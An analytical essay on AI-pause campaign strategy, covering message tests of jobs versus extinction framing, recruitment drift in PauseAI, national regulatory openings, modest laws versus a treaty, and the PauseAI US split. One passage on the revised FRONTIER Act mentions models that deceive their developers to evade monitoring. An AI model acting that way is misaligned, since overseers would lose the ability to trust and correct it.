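"Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries, are well educated, use AI heavily and protest more than most. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to think AI could soon do almost everything in their job. "World Guardians", about 31 million people, are older, better off and socially progressive. They feel fairly safe in their own jobs but worry about future generations, climate change and AI in warfare. A message about job loss seems well suited to the first group and less so to the second, though both live in the same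 countries.

The researchers picked these groups because their members were already concerned and politically active. They did not test the 18 messages on these groups or on anyone outside the United States.

### What Britons said after reading

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. The trial tested eleven arguments about AI, including ones about environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction. Rogers (2026), in *The data center fight is going global*, reports that the environmental argument ranked first for willingness to act and the extinction argument ranked last. The jobs argument ranked much lower than the environmental one, although jobs were the problem people mentioned most often without prompting.

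The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives some of the trial's scores on an index with environmental harm at 100.

| Argument | American test, October 2025 | British trial, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental harm | Not tested | 100 |
| Jobs | Highest | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | Not tested | 38 |
| Children | Second highest | Not tested separately |
| Human extinction | Lowest | 14 |

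Index scores are not effect sizes. A score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers were willing to act, and the scores alone cannot show whether the gap between first and last place would matter much in a real campaign.

The two studies' results on jobs may differ partly because they tested different arguments. Environmental harm was the most successful argument in Britain, but it was not an option in the American study. The methods also differed. One study asked people to compare four short messages, while the other had them read about one problem and then say what they would do. National circumstances may also matter, but these two studies cannot separate their effect from the differences in arguments and methods.

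Social Change Lab found that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, but campaigners should be careful with this result. The trial randomised the arguments, not the anger they provoked, so people already inclined to act may have been quicker to get angry. Research on climate messages does not clearly favour anger either. A study of 17 messages with 31,324 Americans found that positive messages did most to encourage collective action, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026).

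### Concern, willingness and action

Studies of AI messages measure at least three things: concern (how worried people say they are), willingness (what they say they would do about it) and action (what they actually do, such as signing a petition, writing to a legislator or going to a meeting). A message can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Jobs illustrate the gap between concern and willingness. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reported a King's College London survey in which seven in ten British people worried about AI's economic effects and six in ten expected it to destroy more jobs than it created. Yet jobs scored well below the environment in the British trial. In the American focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain, which may explain the low score.

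The evidence in favour of talking about extinction mostly concerns the first outcome. Hoes and Gilardi ran experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain and found that stories about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites this finding as evidence against its own position. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a test in which the most compelling story was a hypothetical one about a single identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, while the other stories came from news reports. Extinction messages may therefore do badly partly because campaigners describe extinction abstractly, and a better story might narrow the gap.

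Estimates of public concern differ. Trippenbach and colleagues describe worry about losing control of AI as steady at around 60%, while *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. Both cite the Seismic Foundation. Different question wording might explain the discrepancy, but a campaigner could use the two figures to support opposite conclusions.

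Supporting a ban is also different from finding extinction a good reason to act. In a March 2026 poll of 1,004 likely American voters, published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 69% wanted to prohibit superintelligence. Although the poll comes from campaigners for such a ban, it suggests that the two message studies are evidence against the extinction frame but little evidence against demanding a pause.

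Real action is the hardest outcome to study. Over a quarter of participants in the British trial signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention. But signing takes a few seconds, and the overall figure does not show which arguments produced the signatures. Social Change Lab had itself warned in its Manifund funding application that messages that work in a controlled setting might not mobilise people outside it.

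*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares PauseAI's largest march, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But marching in London takes a day, much longer than signing a petition. The march also made a worldwide demand, while the petition sought a decision that local officials could make within months. This difference in target probably explains much of the difference in results.

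### Would other countries give the same ranking?

Climate researchers have tested the same messages on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries, according to Resilience. AI campaigners lack a comparable test. Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reported that telling people about the scientific consensus on climate change raised support for climate policy by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada. If responses to AI messages vary in the same way, a centre that tested its message in one country and sent it to every chapter would reduce public support in some countries.

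But those two countries are extreme cases. The study averaged about 940 people per country, divided among several messages, so chance alone would produce some large differences. The overall results are a better guide, and they depended on which outcome was measured. Gloomy messages were very effective at getting people to share climate information online, but made them less willing to take part in a tree-planting scheme, which required more effort. An extinction message about AI could likewise spread widely but recruit few volunteers.

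Even well-known messages can prove less persuasive when researchers retest them. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate three highly cited strategies and found only limited evidence that they persuaded anyone. They then tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans, and six had some effect. AI campaigners have only two studies to draw on, compared with the decades of research available to climate campaigners, and both studies predate the surge in public concern of September 2026.

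Nationality may not be the best way to divide the public. Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass* sorts British adults into six mindsets, based partly on who they think wins and loses from change, and finds that these predict responses to messages better than any single demographic characteristic. Even a chapter that understands its country may therefore need several messages. If the same mindsets exist in many countries, the centre could develop a message for each and let chapters decide which to use where.

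### What about legislators?

Neither experiment tested politicians, whom ControlAI and many PauseAI chapters brief directly. ControlAI won over its British parliamentarians with the extinction argument and a small team. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* put the team at three people. A legislator in a briefing has longer to consider the case than someone reading a one-line message, and can question the speaker. Legislators are also asked to plan for rare disasters as part of their job.

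That record shows that the argument can work on some legislators. Without a comparison group, it can't show that warnings about extinction work better on them than warnings about jobs or national security would. Parliamentarians who agreed to a meeting may also have been more sympathetic than the rest.

A campaign can talk to the public about jobs and to legislators about extinction, but it also has to persuade the people it recruits through jobs to ask for a treaty. A volunteer for PauseAI Australia recalled a politician's staff saying that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. If constituents start writing in about jobs, the office can respond by offering retraining.

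### "AI is not just coming for your job"

PauseAI is attempting this in its second international campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job". Da Rui and Fournes describe employment as an accessible way into a deeper conversation about catastrophic risk. The French chapter's version included a public survey that Le Monde reported, same-day demonstrations in three cities, and an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers. Six partner organisations took part, and the chapter collected over seventy testimonies.

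Sociologists have a vocabulary for what the campaign is trying to do. In a 1986 article on frame alignment, David Snow and three colleagues described four ways in which a movement can connect its view of a problem with the views of people it wants to recruit:

- Bridging connects compatible views that nobody has yet linked, for example by reaching people who already agree with the movement but have never organised.
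- Amplification strengthens a value or belief that people already hold.
- Extension widens the movement's message to include things that matter to potential recruits but were incidental to its original aims.
- Transformation replaces people's existing understanding of a problem with a new one.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the Future of Life Institute, is mainly an example of bridging. It lists several reasons for opposing a rush to superintelligence, from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to extinction, and people can sign for any of them without having to win other signatories over to their own reason. The signatories include Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump (Semafor, *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”*, 2025).

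PauseAI's jobs campaign starts with extension, because PauseAI was not founded to address employment. But the words "not just" imply that the campaign also aims for transformation. A translator who sees AI as cheap competition would have to start seeing it as something that could escape everyone's control, including that of the company selling it. This is a much larger change of mind than adding a second complaint about the same employer.

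Amplification might make the step from redundancy to superintelligence smaller. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Tech-Positive Urbanites in their focus groups talked about AI at work as part of a wider loss of control. Da Rui and Fournes similarly present the AI race as a handful of companies threatening people's self-determination. A campaign could build on the belief that people should have a say in decisions that change their lives, which applies to both issues. But "control" has two meanings here. The employee wants control back from management, whereas PauseAI also warns that management may not be able to control the system. Someone who understands only the first meaning might be satisfied if the union got a seat on the company's AI committee.

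Suppose that a leaflet about extinction brings in 25 volunteers, all of whom want a treaty, while a leaflet about jobs brings in 100 who do not yet want one. The jobs leaflet produces more supporters of a treaty only if over a quarter of its recruits change their minds. If 40 do, the movement gains 15 more supporters of the treaty than it would have from the extinction leaflet, along with 60 members who do not support it. Both message experiments tested the arguments separately, so they cannot show whether people who join over jobs later come to worry about extinction.

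### Recruits who came for something else

Those other members are the basis of the drift objection, which is that a movement recruiting on one issue will gradually become a movement about that issue. The objection has some support inside PauseAI. In a reply to da Rui and Fournes, a director of its Australian chapter estimated that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances about AI. He called the danger of becoming "an anti-AI vehicle" real.

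He answered that the chapter keeps extinction at the centre of what it tells politicians and journalists. If somebody raises data centres, its volunteers try to stick to the facts and then return to extinction. PauseAI's charter supports this by forbidding chapters to contradict its common positions. Another reader welcomed the approach but said it was quite different from what they had seen of PauseAI in Britain. One estimate and one impression are weak evidence, but they suggest that chapters with the same rules may handle the problem differently.

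The Australian approach controls what spokespeople say, and probably works while committed founders do most of the speaking. It is less secure over several years, because spokespeople and organisers come from the membership and PauseAI deliberately trains recruits to recruit and lead others. If half of each intake cares mainly about jobs, some of the next national leads will too. Benford also found that extension led to more internal disputes in the American nuclear disarmament movement, both about ideological purity and about which group should work on what.

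A more hopeful possibility is that people adopt a movement's beliefs after joining. Da Rui and Fournes cite research showing that recruitment happens largely through existing relationships. They also cite McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in 1964, which found that ties to other participants and earlier organising experience distinguished those who went from those who withdrew better than strength of conviction did. Friends in a chapter may well change what a new member worries about. But everyone who applied to Freedom Summer already believed in its aims, so the study is a poor guide to recruits who don't share the central belief.

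Some potential recruits have considered the arguments for extinction risk and rejected them. One commenter on *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* thought the arguments were wrong and would not join a movement devoted only to extinction risk, but would join one about harms that are already visible. A jobs campaign could attract this person, but a few meetings would probably not change their mind about extinction.

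PauseAI could find out which side is right at modest cost. It could randomly send new visitors to a sign-up page about jobs, one about extinction, or one that moves from jobs to extinction, and then track the people who join over the following year. *Tell, don’t ask* (Shreedhar, 2026) describes a campaign with Extinction Rebellion that tested messages on social media, so activists and researchers have already worked together in this way. The useful measures would be how many recruits are still active, how many have written to a legislator and what they asked for, and who has become an organiser. Running the same test in several chapters would also show whether the best opening argument differs between countries.

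It would be especially revealing to ask members whether they would still want a pause if the government guaranteed an income to everyone who lost work to AI. If most of those who joined over jobs say yes after a year, the campaign has changed their minds about the problem. If they say no, they could leave, or try to change the movement's demand, as soon as a government makes a good offer on jobs.

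## Can one demand fit countries with different openings for AI regulation?

An international movement can ask every government for the same treaty, but its requests for national laws need to vary by country. Members of the US Congress can vote on a bill that slows AI development in California. Australian members of parliament have few frontier developers to slow, and in mainland China foreign campaign groups aren't allowed to recruit members. Chapters that want results before a treaty exists need to make requests that someone in their own country can grant, and the movement has to judge whether those requests bring the treaty closer.

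Political scientists describe the conditions that help or hinder a campaign in a particular place as its political opportunity structure. Definitions differ, but four conditions matter most here:

- Access is how easily campaigners and ordinary people can reach decision-makers.
- Blocking points are the stages at which a committee, a second chamber, a president or a court can stop a measure.
- Allies are people inside government who already want something similar.
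- Tolerance of protest is how the authorities treat people who demonstrate or organise.

In 1986 Herbert Kitschelt used the idea to compare campaigns against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. He separated a state's openness to new demands from its ability to carry out its policies. The American system was open but weak at carrying out policy, so opponents could use hearings and courts to delay power stations. The French state was closed and strong, and built its reactors despite large protests. Having many points at which policy can be blocked therefore helps a movement that wants to stop a government project, but it hinders a pause campaign, which usually wants a government to restrain private companies.

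Critics complain that the concept can explain any result after the fact. It is more useful for comparing places before the result is known. The A22 Network's British and German groups, for instance, used similar tactics despite facing very different party politics.

| Place | Access | Main blocking points | Allies | Tolerance of protest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Good, especially for a legislator's own voters | Committees, Senate, president, courts | Members of both parties, state officials | High |
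| European Union | Good in Parliament, weaker with national governments | Commission, Parliament, Council | Individual members of Parliament | Varies by country |
| United Kingdom | Good through local MPs | The government's control of the timetable | Many backbenchers | Fairly high, but low for disruption |
| China | Limited, mainly through experts | The party leadership | Some senior scientists | Very low |
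| Australia | Good | Cabinet, Senate | Few known | Fairly high |

### United States

Congress had three substantial proposals on frontier AI in early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests the models | Main difference |
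|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Two Democrats, one Republican | Government evaluators inside companies | Can limit the pace of development |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Independent organisations | Requires approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Independent organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |

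The SAFE AI Act is the most useful of these to a pause campaign. It would let a federal agency require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues think the agency could also use its powers to ban fully automated AI research. But most of the measures would not start for 18 months. The power to issue emergency orders would come sooner, though the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as targeted at models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The case for a pause mostly concerns models that nobody has built yet, so the power to limit capability growth matters more, even though it would start later.

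In September, Senator Bernie Sanders had unveiled a bill that went further than a pause. According to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, it would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry.

Getting a bill introduced in Congress is much easier than getting it passed. Bills that the present Congress leaves unfinished expire in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The president can also veto a bill. In June the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In September it chose a voluntary accord with six companies instead. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that officials and companies have since agreed deadlines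 for four of the accord's goals. The companies are due to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews.

State legislatures have moved faster. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act applies similar duties from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and will require annual independent audits from 2028. All three laws make companies more open about risk, but none limits how capable a model may become.

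On 7 December, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and state Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill to limit the share of computing power that the largest AI companies devote to having AI improve itself. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would cover the five fastest-moving companies and that the Office of Emergency Services would adjust the limits every quarter. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the wider package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

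PauseAI US already combines its demand for a treaty with federal and state campaigns. Californian members can now ask their legislators to pass the cap, and members elsewhere can ask Congress to keep the SAFE AI Act's power over the pace of AI development. Either would help a treaty by giving officials practice at measuring what happens inside AI companies, which treaty inspectors would also have to do.

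State campaigns cannot produce a treaty, because the US Constitution forbids states to make them. Only the president can open negotiations with China, and the Senate must then approve any resulting treaty by a two-thirds vote. A chapter that lobbied only in Sacramento could win a strong state law without making any progress on negotiations.

### European Union

The European Union already has binding rules for powerful models. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document the models and summarise the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can fine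 a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to withdraw a model from the market.

In July 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the Act. Rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, will now start in December 2027, and rules for AI in certain regulated products in August 2028. The postponement does not cover the duties on general-purpose models. A European chapter can therefore ask the Commission to enforce existing law, and enforcement needs no vote in Parliament.

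A pause would need more than the Act, which generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. A company could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally. Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the Act through the European Parliament, raised this subject at PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026. Organisers report that he thought the code of practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the Act, could extend to models that companies use internally. This would let officials attach conditions to a model before its release, though it would not halt development.

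WeMove Europe's petition, which PauseAI supports, goes well beyond this. Under its proposal, companies would have to prove that their most powerful systems are safe by design before building them, and development would stop on any system that shows dangerous capabilities until somebody can guarantee its safety. The Commission would have to propose such a law, which would then need approval from Parliament and a qualified majority of national governments, meaning at least 15 of the 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The petition also calls for the EU to lead work towards a global oversight committee. National leaders and the Commission could begin that work without changing the Act.

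Enforcement could help a treaty because the Act applies to any company, including American and Chinese ones, that offers its models in Europe. It could also delay a treaty if officials present the Act as evidence that Europe has already dealt with the problem. The postponements make that claim less convincing, but they also suggest that many governments would resist a stricter law.

### United Kingdom

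Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but the government does not appear to have introduced a bill to create them. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it needs the companies' agreement to access them.

British MPs are fairly easy to reach because they hold regular meetings for constituents. PauseAI's British chapter has used this access well. Da Rui and Fournes report that 60 policymakers signed its open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The company had not given Britain's AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the letter accused it of breaking its safety commitments. A few months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The chapter's organisers think the letter helped, although Google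 may have had other reasons.

Support from backbenchers is much less useful for passing a law. The government controls most of the time for debating bills in the House of Commons, and a bill it opposes rarely passes. But if a government with a majority adopts a proposal, opponents have fewer chances to block it than they would in the United States. A British chapter should probably judge its progress by ministers' commitments more than by the number of MPs who sign.

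In spring 2026 the chapter called for a law making developers liable for harm, which it considered the most useful AI law Britain could realistically pass soon. It also sought an amendment to a cybersecurity bill so that the institute would hear about attacks that use AI in new ways. Parliament could grant both of these modest requests. Neither would slow development directly, though liability might make companies more careful.

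The prime minister could help a treaty more directly by hosting talks, as Fournes suggested in September. Da Rui and Fournes think a pause needs a government with enough standing to bring the others together, and they point to Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. China and the United States both signed the declaration there, and Britain could invite them again without passing a law. But meetings could become a substitute for agreement. Governments held further summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi without negotiating a pause, and Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris declaration.

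### China

Chinese officials already discuss some of the dangers that concern PauseAI. Da Rui and Fournes cite a 2024 meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee, which called for systems to oversee AI safety, and a 2025 government framework that added loss of control to the risks it covers. Chinese rules require companies to register many public AI services and assess their security before launch. Leading Chinese scientists have signed international warnings about catastrophic risk.

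None of this amounts to support for a pause. Da Rui and Fournes also mention a reported plan to spend $295 billion on data centres. A government can worry about losing control of AI and still want to build it first, as several Western governments do. The official documents are decent evidence that China would discuss shared limits, but they only weakly suggest that it would stop developing AI.

A normal PauseAI chapter could not operate in mainland China. A 2017 law requires foreign NGOs to register with the police and forbids them to recruit members there or fund political activities. Independent Chinese groups also usually need official approval to register, and demonstrators need police permission. PauseAI's targets for chapters include regular public protests, which could put volunteers in Shanghai at serious risk. Greenpeace kept its Beijing office by giving up confrontation and pursuing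 aims that the central government shared.

The realistic requests are therefore for cooperation between experts. Foreign scientists can propose joint work with Chinese colleagues on testing models or checking compliance with a treaty, and officials in Beijing can permit or sponsor it. This work might help negotiators by settling technical questions early, but it could also give both governments a harmless project to announce while they continue the AI race.

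Governments can negotiate with China about AI without a Chinese mass movement. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was narrow, included no inspections, and required neither country to give up much. A pause would require them to give up far more, so the statement is a poor precedent for the treaty that PauseAI wants.

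### Australia

Australia has an active PauseAI chapter but little control over frontier development. In 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI. But the National AI Plan it published in December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute. The plan predates the warnings and incidents of 2026, so ministers may now be willing to go further.

Companies could easily obey an Australian law against training superintelligence by doing the training elsewhere. The law would have some value as a public commitment, and would prevent developers from using Australia to escape other countries' rules. The government has more influence as a customer. It could refuse to buy AI systems from companies that do not allow independent safety tests, and ministers could do much of this without new legislation.

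The most relevant request is that Australia publicly call for treaty negotiations and recruit other middle-sized countries to do the same. The prime minister and foreign minister can decide to do this, although a new law to carry out the treaty would have to pass both houses of parliament. Washington and Beijing would find a joint call from many governments harder to ignore than one from Australia alone, but neither would have to accept it. The request is also unlikely to become a substitute for a treaty, because its purpose is to get one negotiated.

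### When would the pause end?

Campaigns in these places all ask for restraint, but they differ on whether and when it should end. WeMove Europe's petition opens by asking for a pause until companies can prove to independent evaluators that their systems are safe, but its final demand is for a pause until a global treaty is drafted. Governments can draft a treaty years before it takes effect, so a pause under the final demand could end with no binding rules in place. PauseAI US would prevent smarter-than-human AI until people know how to make it safe. Sanders would ban superintelligence permanently, and California would revise its limits every three months.

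These differences would matter in a negotiation. An American president who had promised voters a permanent ban would find it hard to accept a treaty that expired after a few years. Chinese negotiators might suspect that an American pause would end as soon as American companies had passed a test of their own design. A movement can let chapters ask for different national measures but still require them all to state the same condition for ending an international pause. PauseAI's published statement already includes such a condition, which is that people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control.

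### Do modest laws help or delay a treaty?

Supporters of step-by-step demands argue that small laws build capacity and credibility. A regulator needs staff, tests and legal powers before it can enforce anything stronger. A campaign that helps pass a law also learns how the legislature works and gives its volunteers a reason to stay. PauseAI's British chapter supports liability rules partly because they might increase its influence. Da Rui and Fournes similarly expect an organised public to help any serious safety policy, not just a pause.

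The opposing argument is that modest laws let governments claim the problem is solved. Ministers can point to audits when campaigners ask for a halt, companies can say they already obey strict rules, and voters may lose interest. The White House accord is a plausible example, since Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it kept the United States on a path of self-regulation.

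A simple calculation shows where the two sides really differ. Suppose that a treaty would remove the danger entirely. The total risk is then

(1 − T) × R

where T is the chance of getting a treaty in time and R is the chance of catastrophe without one. Suppose also that an audit law makes the public complacent and cuts T by a fifth, but makes AI safer and cuts R from 20% to 17%. These numbers are invented.

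| Chance of a treaty without the law | Chance with the law | Risk without the law | Risk with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 18% | 15.6% |
| 60% | 48% | 8% | 8.8% |

A modest law that causes some complacency is still worth having if a treaty is unlikely, but it does more harm than good if a treaty is likely. People who are optimistic about a treaty therefore have more reason to worry about such laws than people who have nearly given up on one. This calculation assumes that the law makes a treaty less likely, whereas supporters of small steps think it makes one more likely.

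### The FRONTIER Act as a test

The FRONTIER Act is a good test of these arguments because its sponsors revised it twice in public. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released the first version, a draft, on 4 June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override state laws on AI development for three years. Trump had already issued an executive order against state AI rules, and Democrats including Beyer tried to repeal that order, according to the Office of Rep. Don Beyer's *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation*.

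The Obernolte-Trahan bill was close to what critics of modest laws fear, a weak national law that would also prevent stronger ones. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called the proposal disastrous. The Democrats who chair the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy refused to support it in their *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026). Opposition crossed party lines, with the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoting the conservative Republican Chip Roy as calling a federal override a "non-starter".

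The sponsors spent seven weeks collecting comments and introduced a revised bill on 21 July. It narrowed the override and strengthened several duties:

- Large developers would pay penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).
- Licensed outside organisations would check the largest developers.
- Companies would have to report a model that deceived its developer to evade monitoring, if this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by a privacy think tank, had noted that the June draft left deception out.

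In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, credited the sponsors with engaging with critics. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation was less satisfied and asked for more changes in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). By December the revised bill no longer overrode stronger state laws. It had also lost a formal Republican sponsor, though Trahan was still talking to Obernolte.

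This history supports engaging with a modest bill and refusing a bad version equally well. The sponsors heard from people who offered amendments and from people who rejected the draft outright, and outsiders can't tell which group influenced them more. It also helped that AI incidents and public warnings became much more prominent between July and December.

The bill did not stop politicians from asking for more, since the SAFE AI and MONITOR proposals came months later. But the bill hasn't passed, and complacency would be more likely once a law was in force. California offers some evidence of what happens then. Less than a year after SB 53 took effect, state officials proposed a limit on self-improving AI, to be set by the office that already receives SB 53's incident reports. The modest law there seems to have built capacity without ending the debate.

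SB 53 has also been useful to a company that wants weaker federal powers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a Politico report on a draft bill that resembled California's AI laws in its language but would override some state laws. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A pause campaign would struggle to meet that test before a dangerous model existed.

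Whether a bill allows stronger laws therefore seems more important than how modest it is. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". Chapters could support a weak law that sets a minimum and oppose one that prevents later restrictions, whatever else it contains. They could apply the same rule in Europe, where a law that stopped member states from acting would create a similar problem.

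### Would Western chapters restrain only Western developers?

PauseAI's chapters can pressure elected governments but not the Chinese leadership. Critics conclude that a successful movement would slow American and European companies while Chinese ones continued. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company might catch up about six months after an American pause, which supports this objection.

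Da Rui and Fournes reply that PauseAI asks for a binding international treaty, "never a unilateral pause". A treaty that China has not joined would not meet that demand. But in 2024 PauseAI urged individual countries to stop training the most powerful systems immediately, and WeMove Europe's petition asks the EU to stop dangerous development without making this depend on other governments. Chapters can't give Da Rui and Fournes's reply convincingly if their current petitions contradict it.

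National measures also differ in how much they would slow a country's AI development. Incident reports and audits would probably delay a company only a little. A tight cap on self-improving AI could delay it much more, and California's cap would apply only to companies under the state's jurisdiction. The AI Act applies more evenly to foreign and domestic companies, because a Chinese company that sells a model in Europe has to follow it, but it doesn't cover models that a company never offers there.

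Even if every chapter asks only for a treaty, voters could push an American president to sign one quickly while nobody could push Xi, so the United States might accept weak inspections. The American nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s met the same suspicion, and asked for a mutual, verifiable freeze. The Soviet authorities harassed independent peace activists at home, yet in 1987 the two governments signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles and allowed inspections on each other's territory. A treaty therefore doesn't require a free protest movement on both sides, but both governments must see an advantage in it. The missile treaty did not require either government to give up a technology that its economy might depend on, as an AI treaty might.

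PauseAI hopes to reduce the imbalance by building chapters and partnerships in Asia. Groups in Japan, South Korea or India could show that the demand is not purely Western, and those countries' governments have their own relations with Beijing. But these groups would still not give Chinese citizens a safe way to join.

Campaigners could also push to write the condition into national law. Congress could authorise a halt that takes effect once China accepts the same limits and inspectors can check them. That would answer the charge of unilateral restraint, and Beijing would know in advance what the United States was prepared to do. But a condition gives other countries a veto. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and three decades later several of them, including China and the United States, still have not.

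## How does one AI risk group's conduct affect the others?

An AI risk group often has to answer for the conduct of other groups, even ones it has never worked with. The problem is worst for groups that share a name, but journalists and politicians also connect groups that share only a cause. In 2026 this problem led PauseAI to break publicly with PauseAI US.

### Two organisations with one name

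In their mid-2026 appeal, da Rui and Fournes noted that PauseAI US is "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach". Commenters doubted that the note would achieve much. One argued that any credit either organisation earned would also go to the other unless one of them changed its name. Another complained that the appeal did not explain how closely the two were originally linked. PauseAI's website also blurred the distinction, as in early 2026 it still described PauseAI US as one of the network's national organisations.

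The American group has also had to answer for the international one. In April 2026 somebody attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and reporters learned that the suspect had posted on PauseAI's Discord server. They questioned Holly Elmore, the founder and head of PauseAI US. She replied that the server was public, global and separate from the channels her group used for organising, as Goldman reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

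The evidence that PauseAI has lost support because of the shared name is anecdotal. In the online discussion *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, one person recalled hesitating to join the British chapter because they thought PauseAI endorsed Elmore's approach. Another said they had disliked PauseAI for about a year because of things the American group had done. Both were commenting on a specialist AI safety forum, so people who know less about the field probably confuse the two organisations even more easily.

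### The dispute over criticising individuals

Elmore publicly criticises people who work for AI companies, and sometimes people who associate with them. *The moral critic of the AI industry*, an interview with her, gives the example of a researcher who announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, though he believed the technology such companies were building had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. The interviewer had some sympathy for his reasoning, but Elmore condemned the decision. She has said that her posts represent the outlook of PauseAI US, so critics treat them as the organisation's policy.

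Her critics mainly complain that she attacks potential allies. One of her targets, who works on AI safety, called her criticism personal and unfair and said it made working with PauseAI US very difficult. He asked both organisations to object and said both refused. Other critics pointed to her call for Nuremberg-style trials of AI company staff. Safety researchers inside the companies can produce evidence that campaigners could show to politicians, but they have little reason to help people who want to prosecute them. A defender of the idea replied that asking a court to judge dangerous conduct is the civilised alternative to violence.

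Elmore's colleagues consider the confrontation useful. PauseAI US's development director argued that people who join AI companies otherwise hear almost nothing but praise. A supporter thought Elmore's example made it easier for others to express moral criticism. According to one reader's summary, Elmore argues that polite criticism is too easy to ignore in an emergency, and that calling people out brings in donations and recruits.

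This fits PauseAI US's theory of change. The group expects most of its benefit to come from moving the "Overton window", the range of policies people consider acceptable, so that more moderate safety measures become possible. But one commenter doubted that abrasive moral condemnation had worked well in animal advocacy, Elmore's previous field.

Nobody seems to have measured either effect. PauseAI US can count the volunteers and donations that follow a harsh post, but not the people who decide against joining a chapter in another country. It could therefore judge its strategy a success even if the movement as a whole lost support.

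PauseAI took a different approach, set out in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*. Later in 2026, its chief executive told supporters by email that PauseAI "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". The chief executive approved of pointing out harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character as inconsistent with nonviolence.

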